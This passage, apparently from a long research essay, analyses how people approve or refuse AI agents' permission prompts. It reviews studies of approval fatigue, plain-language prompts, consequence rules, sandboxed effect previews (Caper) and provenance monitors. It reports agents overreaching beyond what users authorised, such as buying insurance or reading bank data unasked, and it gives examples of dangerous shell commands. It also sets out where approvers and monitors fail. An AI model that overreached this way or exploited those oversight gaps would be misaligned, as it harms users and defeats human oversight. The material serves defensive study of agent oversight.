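Players who expected trouble did far better than Anthropic's testers, even though they were timed. If the two groups were equally skilled, the testers failed mostly because they didn't notice or didn't care, but that is a big assumption. Many players came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, so suspicion was justified much more often than it would be at work. The data are also somewhat noisy because a few people skipped the game and sent made-up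 scores directly to the server, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*

The players also blocked many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes build output that the next build will recreate, and 43% of the time they blocked a command that freed a network port. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

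This suggests that many players reacted to how a command looked. Someone who refuses anything that starts with `rm -rf` will block the command that wipes the computer, but also a routine clean-up. The same person may allow `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, because `cat` only displays a file. Recognising a few frightening words is part of understanding commands, but it misses harmful commands that look ordinary, as those that steal passwords and keys tend to.

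Some decisions depended on facts that only the user could know. Players split almost evenly over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a settings file for the command line. Some developers keep secret keys in that file, so whether the command leaks anything depends on the computer. The computer's owner can judge this better than any outside reviewer, if they stop to think about it.

To study how oversight fails, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded the gaze, clicks and physiological signals of 36 people who completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect. Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check visibly failed. Reviewing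 finished code differs from answering an approval prompt, but the study suggests we shouldn't assume that people who look at the evidence will understand it.

Users can also choose not to care. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one user described knowingly skipping checks and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Anthropic's testers had a better reason not to care. They were working in a controlled or isolated environment, so a tester who thought "nothing here can really break" was correct. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in such an environment.

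To help separate the explanations, the researcher could hide the prompt straight after the click and ask the tester what the command would have done. Testers who couldn't remember the command probably hadn't noticed it, those who remembered it but described it wrongly hadn't understood it, and the rest knew what they were approving. The answers would matter for design because a key that explains the command, for example, can help only an approver who has already stopped to wonder about it.

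### What a 97% approval rate can prove

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The March account put it at 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but we can't tell from the approval rate without also knowing what share of prompts should be refused.

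Take an invented batch of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and three approvers who each refuse 300:

| Approver | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Approval rate | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 95 of 100 | 205 of 9,900 | 97% | 5% |
| Catches as few as Anthropic's testers | 14 of 100 | 286 of 9,900 | 97% | 86% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97% | 97% |

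All three reviewers have the same approval rate, although one is excellent and another isn't reading at all. Their legitimate approval rates are also nearly the same, between 97% and 98%. Only the unsafe approval rate distinguishes them, and nobody can calculate it from a log of clicks without knowing which requests were harmful.

An approval rate of 97% would prove poor review if many more than 3% of prompts deserved refusal. If 10% did, people who refused only 3% of all prompts must have allowed at least seven in ten of the harmful ones. But the true share is probably much lower. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include a block by auto mode. If every session has 50 reviewed actions and each session with a block has only one, auto mode blocks one action in 500, and an approver who always agreed with it would approve 99.8%. By that standard,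 people who approve 97% are refusing many harmless requests, perhaps because they want the agent to do the work another way.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful between the two reports, or the agents may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. The fall in refusals during the experiment is better evidence that users' attention faded, because every swapped command was dangerous.

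The permission rules users set are more worrying than their individual approvals. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share who allow every shell command at 5%, and says another 43% have rules for an interpreter, a program that runs other code. One such rule is `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts with `python`. Because a Python program can delete a folder or upload a file, this narrow-looking rule lets the agent do either without asking.

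The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week, and 62% had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still answer, so it excludes commands that run without one.

### What practitioners report

In a study by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, while some said they skim them or approve by default. Some said they check only certain parts, with 31.8% looking at the file that the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or the title. Many gave more than one of these answers, so they evidently do different things at different times.

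Partial checks like these can work, but each misses some risks. Checking the file name would catch an attempt to read `~/.aws/credentials`, but not an attempt to send an ordinary report to a stranger's server, because the problem there is the address. Someone who looks only at the command name sees `rm` whether the target is a temporary folder or the whole disk.

The self-reports are hard to reconcile with the experiment. If 47.7% of Anthropic's testers had read the dangerous prompt carefully, and everyone who read it had refused, about 500 of them would have refused, but only 143 did. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the groups, since the two studies involved different people and the testers had less at stake. But the survey answers aren't entirely consistent with each other either. 70.1% of the practitioners said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than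 said they read requests carefully. Perhaps some of them count a glance at the file name as close attention.

People also seem to treat reading as safer than it is. Nearly all the practitioners (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access, while 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. A command that prints a file of passwords is read-only but exposes sensitive data. Whether an approver who holds both views refuses it depends on whether they recognise the file from its path. Players of the game missed this kind of command most often.

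Wu and colleagues found that 64% of the developers they surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues note that this can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. Surprisingly, the habit was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They can't tell whether the knowledge or the habit came first, but the result counts against the idea that people approve carelessly only because they haven't heard what can go wrong.

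Practitioners give a lot of weight to whether an action fits the task. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a poor fit made almost as many people reluctant as a request to delete files did (69.2%). An unexpected request makes 63.6% of respondents look more closely. When an agent asks to delete something, one interviewee asks why and, if there is a good reason, prefers to delete it by hand.

The user should be better than a machine at checking whether they authorised an action. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode missed in its March test and found that, in most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows whether they meant that. But if the prompt shows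 only `git push --force`, they first have to work out that the command can overwrite history.

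## Judging a plain-language description of an action

If a prompt replaced `git push --force` with "Overwrite the project's shared history with your copy", the user would no longer need to know the command, but would still have to decide whether they had asked for that. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) examined how people make this decision from plain-language descriptions. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who work outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. They saw every action as a short plain sentence, along with the recipient, amount or data involved, and saw the tool's technical name only if they clicked an icon.

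### Seven actions nobody asked for

Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its stated goals. These included adding a confirmed trip to the calendar and booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying travel insurance and reading the user's bank transactions.

Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

- In the approve-everything group, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
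- In the automated-review group, a model had judged each action in advance against the user's task. It let eight run and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. This group had 44 people.
- In the rules group, 35 people began by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

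| | Approve everything | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the approve-everything group and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group late in recruitment without random assignment, but the gap was no smaller among the first 100 submissions, which preceded this change.

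Blocking overreach prevented little useful work. The approve-everything group let through 94.1% of the required actions, and the automated-review group let through 96.9%. Completion was also high in the rules group.

The approve-everything group is the best guide to the effect of plain language, because its members decided on every action themselves. They approved 96 of 238 overreach requests, an unsafe approval rate of 40%. They were far from approving blindly, since they refused overreach about ten times as often as they refused required actions. Their 60% refusal rate is much higher than the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command, but the difference may not be due to plain language. The people, tasks and harms were all different, and bad requests made up seven of every 18 prompts in this study, compared with one per session in Anthropic's.

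### Testing the explanations

The approval rates varied a lot between actions:

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Automated review | Own rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
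| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

People may have approved actions that looked helpful, though this explains the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Confirming a flight is free and useful, while a public post about being away doesn't help with the trip and tells strangers that the house may be empty. But the approve-everything group allowed deleting an old timesheet exactly as often as travel insurance, even though the deletion has nothing to do with travelling and can't be undone. Excluding the airport call, that group still approved 66 of 204 requests, or about a third.

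Agents seem prone to overreach that looks helpful. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what their users authorised, found that agents strayed more often under ordinary, benign pressures than under malicious injected instructions. An approver watching for attacks may therefore miss the more common problem.

Another possible explanation is that the stakes were low. The $12 and the private messages weren't the participants' own, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Yan lists this as a limitation, and the results don't rule it out. But the approval rate for the public post was low, so participants didn't treat all the actions as equally unimportant. People might refuse more often if a real assistant asked to read their real messages, or less often if they were busy and had come to like the assistant.

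Participants may also have forgotten what the task was. An approver who sees "Read your recent bank transactions" learns what the assistant will do but not whether anyone asked for it. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants about similar cases in different words, such as an assistant looking through "your financial accounts, which you didn't ask it to open". People in the rules group later saw 56 prompts for kinds of overreach that they had individually said the assistant should "never" do on its own, and they approved 24 of them. Some of these reversals may have happened because the earlier question made it clear that the action was unrequested and the later prompt didn't. Some people may also have changed their minds when they saw the actual case.

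An experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much forgetting the user's original instruction could matter. Reviewers who saw an action with its exact arguments approved 43.3% of the malicious proposals. Reviewers who also saw the instruction and a log of earlier events still approved 32.5%. Because the instruction and the log were shown together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from being reminded of the instruction.

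Fatigue doesn't explain much. The automated-review group saw only ten prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with about 8 in the approve-everything group, but approved slightly more of the overreach. Yan had also told this group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. Every prompt was therefore a sign that something might be wrong, and the group still approved 46% of the overreach.

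People may have known they hadn't asked for the action and been happy to have it anyway. This is the most awkward explanation for anyone counting errors, because someone whose assistant offers to call the airport can reasonably say yes. *MobileGrail* (2026), which develops safety checks for agents that operate phones, offers a useful rule for where a request ends. The agent may look up details the user left out, but may not add operations. An agent that has to put a hotel's address in the calendar may take it from the booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent needs the user's specific permission to follow it. By this rule, the assistant is right to ask about the airport call, and a user who says yes has extended the task.

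So some of the 96 approvals were probably not mistakes. To find out how many, a researcher could ask people after each approval whether they had requested the action and whether they want it. People who wrongly say they requested it have lost track of the task. Those who say they didn't request it but want it have chosen to extend the task, and those who say no to both have approved something they don't want.

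### Understanding, authorisation and preference

Understanding an action means knowing what it will do. Authorisation is about whether it falls within what the user asked for, and preference is about whether the user wants it to happen. A plain sentence helps directly only with understanding. Yan's actions show how authorisation and preference can come apart:

| | The user wants it | The user doesn't want it |
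|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | Message the roommate about the trip | Book the airport ride, if $35 turns out to be more than the user would pay |
| The user didn't ask for it | Call the airport to confirm the flight | Post publicly about the trip |

A user can sensibly refuse the $35 ride, which the task requires, or allow the airport call, which the task doesn't require. Yan's "overreach blocked" measure counts refusing an unrequested action as a success, whether or not the user would have liked the result. It therefore measures how well people kept the assistant to its task, and is a less reliable guide to whether they got what they wanted.

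Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, came closer to measuring the two separately. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Participants picked the data the assistant would need for a request and decided which data it could share with its tools. Some sharing requests included data the job didn't require, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

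| The data was | The participant thought it was | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Needed | 89% |
| Needed | Not needed | 67% |
| Not needed | Needed | 78% |
| Not needed | Not needed | 38% |

The last row is the most important because it shows that participants shared data in more than a third of the cases where they had correctly judged that the assistant didn't need it. People who wrongly thought such data was needed shared it about twice as often, so their judgement affected the decision but didn't settle it. Participants also withheld 11% of the data that they correctly believed the assistant needed. They were especially protective of some kinds of data, and withheld Social Security numbers about 46% of the time.

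These results make it unlikely that people approve unrequested actions only because they fail to recognise them, although the requests were again imaginary and "needed for the task" isn't quite the same as "authorised by the user". Salerno and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from their study of software practitioners, and recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

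### Where the argument for plain language fails

The case for plain-language prompts is often left implicit. Here it is as a series of premises, with what happened to each in Yan's approve-everything group:

| Premise | Did it hold? |
|---|---|
| The prompt describes the action truthfully and includes the facts that matter. | Yes, because Yan scripted both the actions and their descriptions. |
| Someone who reads the description understands what the action will do. | Probably. "Read your private messages" is hard to misunderstand, though Yan didn't test comprehension. |
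| Someone who understands what the action will do allows it only if they asked for it. | No. This premise fails, because people allowed 40% of the actions they hadn't asked for. |
| If people allow only what they asked for, their approval is meaningful. | This is a definition, so the experiment couldn't test it. |

Without the third premise, we can't conclude that plain language makes approval meaningful. In terms of the three-factor product introduced earlier, a clear sentence can show the risk and make it easier to notice, but the approver still has to refuse.

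A defender of plain language could weaken the failed premise so that it requires only that people asked for, *or* now want, what they allow. This change is reasonable, and it accounts for the airport call. But it needs evidence that approvers want the actions they didn't ask for. A click on "allow" is weak evidence of that, because it often means only that the person saw no reason to object. In the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, participants shared the name of their online workspace in 88.9% of the cases where the assistant didn't need it. They probably didn't object to a travel or calendar tool knowing the name, but it's unlikely that so many of them wanted it to.

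The second premise, that readers understand the description, held in Yan's study partly because the actions were so simple. It is much less likely to hold for technical work. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of data analyses that an AI had carried out in code. The researchers had checked by hand that the explanations were accurate. Each explanation came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three participants who did best would earn a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Participants still missed serious flaws in the analyses, including many that took no technical knowledge to spot.

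In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 and tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. When Virk and Liu divided the explanation into clear steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed, so the layout of plain language matters too. More explanation could make things worse, however. When each step also listed alternative methods, only four of nine caught the same flaw. (On some other tasks the alternatives seemed to help, and with groups this small either result could be chance.)

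Participants were better at criticising what the explanation contained than at noticing what the AI had left out. For example, none of them named a variable that the AI should have added to its sales analysis. This is a problem for approval prompts, because the missing date condition in the hospital query is the same kind of omission.

### Why rules by consequence did not help

Setting rules in advance, when nothing is tempting them, might help people who are too agreeable when an assistant asks. But Yan's participants mostly chose to leave the decision until the assistant asked. The 35 people in the rules group set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Sixteen people chose "ask me first" for all four categories.

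An "ask" rule postpones the decision to the moment when the assistant wants something. The rules group faced 245 cases of overreach, and this is what happened to them:

| Rule | Cases | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Nine in ten actions that ran did so because a person had just approved them. The rules also saved less effort than the drop from 18 prompts to 10.9 suggests. Five of the seven prompts saved per person were for actions outside the four categories, which would have run whatever the user chose. Each person's own rules decided only about two actions, and those rules took around half a minute to write.

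The broad categories were part of the problem. Spending, sending and deleting each covered both required and unrequested actions, so "never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the insurance. The "never" rules that people wrote blocked 11 required actions. But broad categories can't be the whole explanation. In the private-information category, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that every action would be overreach, though, and people who don't know what an assistant will try to do next have good reason to decide case by case.

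Before the simulated day, participants answered two questions per category, one about a requested or plainly harmless action and one about an unrequested action, except that both private-information questions were about unrequested actions. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 53 came from people who had answered the category's two questions differently and would perhaps have liked a narrower rule. Another 51 came from people who had answered "ask me first" both times. They wanted to decide case by case, and finer categories might not have changed that. The remaining ten came from people who had answered "never" twice or "do it automatically" twice.

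People seem more willing to grant standing permission when they can limit what it covers. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) had 16 people compare two kinds of permission prompt. One offered the usual "always allow" for an entire tool, and the other let people limit the permission, for instance to files in one folder or emails to one recipient. Participants granted standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with the limited version and 13.3% with the whole-tool version. They could also write prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and the system turned 45 of 48 into working rules. It couldn't do this for "don't touch my photos", which was too vague.

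This suggests that people will commit when they can see exactly what they are committing to. It doesn't show that they then block more overreach. When an action falls outside a limited permission, the system asks the user again, and the user may approve it.

The rules group approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the approve-everything group, and it is unclear why. Part of the difference may be that the most cautious people chose "never" and so didn't see the prompts, leaving more easy-going people to answer. But this can't explain all of it. Even if everyone whose rule had already settled an action would have refused it, the rules group would have approved 133 of 245 cases, or 54%. Perhaps people who have set up a rule relax because they see the prompt as a sign that the system is working, but this is a guess, and Yan's data can't identify the cause.

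A stricter choice in the private-information category wouldn't have closed the gap either. If the 23 people who chose "ask" there had all chosen "never", they would have stopped another 32 actions. The group would then have blocked 53% of the overreach, still less than people without rules blocked.

### Sorting tools into consequences

Rules like these also need software that identifies which tools spend money and which delete things. In the experiment, Yan assigned every action to its category by hand, so sorting errors couldn't affect the results. A real product would have to sort thousands of tools from different makers, and Yan built and tested a system to do this.

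The system gives a language model each tool's name, description and list of inputs. The model labels what the tool can do (read, delete, send, spend and so on), whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. Three people independently labelled 120 tools for comparison. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100.

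On the 100 test tools, the model picked the right main action 90% of the time, but its full set of action labels matched the human set for only 69%. A tool can do several things, and if the model labels one as "create" but misses that it can also send, a rule against sending won't apply to it. Simpler methods did worse. For example, searching the descriptions for telltale verbs produced a full match for 43% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model.

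Yan then simulated a user who had set "never" for a kind of action. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it, and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools that couldn't. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. However, users can approve those extra prompts. If they did so as readily as the rules group approved overreach, misses would rise back to about 13%.

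The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools. When it labelled ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time. The model reported confidence low enough for the system to ask the user on only three of the 120 tools.

A more basic weakness is that the system labels the tool rather than the particular call. A tool that runs database queries gets the same label whether the agent is counting appointments or deleting them, so the user must block both or allow both. Yan included many hard cases among the 120 tools, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary tools. But all the descriptions were honest, and a malicious tool-maker could write a misleading one. Yan concludes that the system isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

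### The missing comparison with raw commands

None of Yan's groups saw raw commands, so the study doesn't measure how much plain language improves decisions. It shows only that people approve plenty of overreach when the language is plain. Even the direction of the effect isn't obvious for people outside the software industry. Shown a line of code, some would click "allow" to dismiss it, and others would refuse anything they couldn't read.

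The closest experiment with agents, by Hossain and colleagues, suggests that plain descriptions can be too short for reviewers to catch malicious actions. Reviewers who saw only a brief description of each action approved 55.0% of the malicious proposals. Adding the exact tool arguments reduced this to 43.3%, barely changed approval of harmless proposals (91.7% and 90.0%), and increased the typical decision time from 16 to 23 seconds. With only 20 volunteers per version, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and nobody saw the arguments without the description.

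*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) directly compared two ways of showing requests in cryptocurrency wallets, where people approve transactions by signing them. The study recruited 128 people who had used such wallets. Half saw requests as a standard wallet shows them, with long strings of characters or technical fields. The other half also saw a plain-language summary, with important fields highlighted and a green, yellow or red risk label.

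| Request | Risk | Signed, standard wallet | Signed, with summary and risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Let someone else spend an unlimited amount | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

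People signed fewer of the dangerous requests and more of the safe ones, which is a better result than a general increase in caution. This also supports the idea that unreadable prompts make people refuse harmless requests, since about four in ten users of the standard wallet turned down an ordinary login.

The summary may not account for most of the effect, though. When participants described what had helped them, 48 of the 64 in the summary group mentioned the risk labels and colours, and only 12 mentioned the plain-language explanation. Someone can reject a request with a red badge without reading it. The published figures also call for some caution, because percentages such as 36.5% and 9.8% are impossible in groups of 64. They fit groups of 52 and 51, and several of the paper's statistical tests imply roughly the same sample size.

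The wallet users' decision was also different, because they had to recognise a dangerous request, and an unlimited spending permission is dangerous for almost anyone. Yan's participants had to recognise that a fairly harmless action wasn't part of the job. They couldn't learn that from a general-purpose risk label, which would probably be a green badge for a $12 insurance policy.

To isolate the effect of plain language, a researcher could rerun Yan's simulated day and show one group the tool calls, another the plain sentences, and a third both.

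## Judging the effects of an action

An approver cannot identify a harm that depends on the state of the computer from the tool call alone, or from a plain sentence describing it. In the build-command example from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What "clean" does depends on the Makefile, the project's own file of instructions. In one workspace, it deletes only the `build/` folder, which the next build recreates. In the other, it deletes the source code and the project's recorded history. "Remove the build files and recompile" would be a reasonable plain-language label for the command in both workspaces.

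"Deletes the source code and the project's history" describes the command's effect in the second workspace. Anyone who had asked for a clean build would refuse the command. The approver still has to compare that effect with the request, because someone else might want to delete an old project.

Statements about effects can rest on very different evidence. Here are three about the hospital query that was meant to delete 240 duplicate test appointments:

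| Kind of statement | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Software runs the query and records what changes | "Deleted 1,550 records" |
| Prediction | A person or model reads the query and works out what it should do | "Will delete the records from the second test load" |
| The agent's account | The agent puts its own work into words | "Removed the duplicate test appointments" |

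The prediction is wrong because whoever made it didn't know that real bookings have the same label. The agent's account might be based on an observation, a prediction or nothing, and an approver can't tell which from the wording. Observation is the most reliable of the three, but it requires running the action before anyone has approved it.

### Running a command before approving it

*Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a system that lets an approver judge a command by its effects while they can still be undone. Caper saves the state of a sandbox, runs the command there once with the network switched off, and holds back the output. It then sends the approver a short report of what the command did. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and passes the output to the agent. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

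The approver in these tests was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers used 102 tasks in which the command would damage a file that the request didn't mention, and gave each task a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. They then varied what the approver could see:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
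| No approver, everything runs | 71.6% | n/a |
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command, conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command, conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver could tell a harmful task from its harmless twin only when it was shown the observed effects. Without them, it prevented harm mostly by refusing. When it saw the whole conversation, it stopped more harm but also blocked more of the harmless twins. Predicted effects reduced harm about as much as observed effects did (the gap was four tasks out of 102), but they left so much uncertainty that the approver still blocked about three in five of the twins.

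Surprisingly, the approver did best when it saw the command and its observed effects but not the conversation, with harm in 1.0% of tasks and no twins blocked. The damage in these tasks always fell on a file outside the request, so the approver could recognise it without knowing much about the request. It may also have found reasons in the conversation to excuse the damage. This result wouldn't carry over to a case like the old project, where only the request shows whether the deletion is wanted.

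The researchers built these pairs to defeat approvers that read only text, so the gap is wider than it would be in ordinary work. They also used SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 development tasks in which the obvious way to do what the user asks can cause harm. With no approver, 19.7% of those tasks ended in harm. Five systems that judge from text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and Caper reduced it to 6.7%. The share of tasks that ended safely, either completed or declined, was about the same with Caper as with no approver. One of the five systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but the researchers ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier, so its score doesn't measure how well Anthropic's own reviewer would have done.

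A record of what a command did is of little use if it is too long to read. The raw trace of what a command does to the operating system had a median size of 62.5 KB, about as long as 10,000 words of prose. Caper's report had a median size of 0.9 KB, or about 150 words, and over the whole benchmark the reports were 99.4% smaller than the traces. The report keeps lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network, the command's output and any reading of passwords or keys. It also gives the number of events left out, so the approver knows how much of the run it covers.

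A short before-and-after view of each changed text file was worth the space it took up. When the researchers removed it, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and the whole increase came from tasks in which a command overwrote a file. A list of changed files makes a deletion obvious, but it shows an overwritten file only as a change in size.

All of this shows what information an approver needs, but not how people would use it. In one case, the report showed a database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB during what should have been a routine update, and the model correctly inferred that data was being lost. A busy person might miss that, so "three tables deleted" would have been a better description. Models also differ in how they use such information. When a weaker model received the observed effects, it blocked far fewer of the harmless twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%) but allowed slightly more harm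 (33.3% instead of 25.5%). The evidence seems to have moved it toward approving more often than toward blocking, which could easily happen to a person too.

Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox. If the hospital's software ran the appointment query this way, it could restore the 1,550 records, but the 1,310 cancellation texts would already have reached patients unless something had intercepted them. Tools that preview infrastructure changes avoid the problem by calculating the changes rather than making them.

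*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 reports to approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. It proposes a file system that lets the agent work freely but holds back all its changes. At the end, the system shows the user the net result, listing which files are new, changed, renamed or deleted, and the user keeps or discards the changes. The user then makes one decision about effects instead of many guesses about commands. The system still has to ask before the agent reads a secret, because nobody can undo that.

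### Harm that shows only in the history

Caper reports on one command at a time, and some harms don't appear in any single command. Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if an approver can see it in the proposed action and its arguments, and cumulative if recognising it also takes knowledge of earlier events. In the invoice case, sending the file to a stranger would be a local violation because the address is on the screen, whereas sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows is a cumulative one. Observing the send wouldn't expose the cumulative violation, since it would show only that the auditor receives report.csv, as the user expects. An approver who opened the attachment would find the raw rows, but opening it wouldn't reveal every breach, because a single total looks the same whether or not it draws on a customer list that the user had put off limits.

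To catch cumulative violations, software has to remember where things came from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built keeps an ancestry for every file. When the agent writes a new file *z* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the monitor applies the rule

ancestry(*z*) ⊇ ancestry(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(*x*ₖ)

so the new file inherits the history of everything that went into it. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps an input in the ancestry even if the agent copied nothing from it. Ancestry alone isn't enough, however. Honest summary totals also descend from raw invoice rows, so the monitor needs to know whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. If the record is incomplete, the monitor's answer is "unknown" rather than "allowed" or "violation".

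The researchers then tested whether this kind of history helps people. They recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in total), six about harmless proposals and six about malicious ones. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

The fullest interface quoted the user's original restriction at the top and listed the pending action beside the history of the files. Just above the buttons, a statement of the combined effect said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. It didn't say whether this broke the restriction, so the reviewer still had to judge. The reviewer could open the events behind the statement. The chronological log contained the same facts but not the statement.

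| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short action description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and chronological log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, with combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

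Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the top row to the bottom. Of that drop, 22.5 points came from showing more information, since the first three interfaces show progressively more facts. The other 8.3 came from arranging the information better, since the last two interfaces show the same facts.

The gain from arrangement is much less certain than the gain from more information. After adjusting for the mix of people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues put it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Arranging the facts around the effect may therefore not have improved safety. They don't give an interval for the gain from more information, but one of the same width would run from about 11 to 34 points, so that gain is probably real. Comprehension also rose by a large amount with added facts, while its rise from arrangement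 was small and uncertain.

The best-supported benefit of arrangement is speed. People decided about five seconds faster with the combined effect than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. But they didn't find the work noticeably easier, and both fuller interfaces felt far more demanding than the short description.

That effort matters when harm is rare. Suppose one proposal in 200 is malicious and people behave as they did in the study. Moving from the short description to the fullest interface would stop one more harmful action in roughly every 650 prompts. Over those prompts, approvers would spend about three extra hours reading and refuse about 38 more harmless proposals. In practice, habituation could reduce the benefit further.

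The breakdown by type of violation is puzzling. If stating the combined effect works by joining up the history, it should help mainly with cumulative violations. Yet the two kinds improved by similar amounts:

| Violations | Approved with the log | Approved with the combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Local | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Dependent on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

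The third group, which overlaps with the others, showed no improvement, even though help with the history ought to matter most there. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for a harm that passes through several files, and that a step-by-step derivation might work better. Perhaps the other cases improved just because there was less to search through. The groups are so small that chance could have produced the whole pattern.

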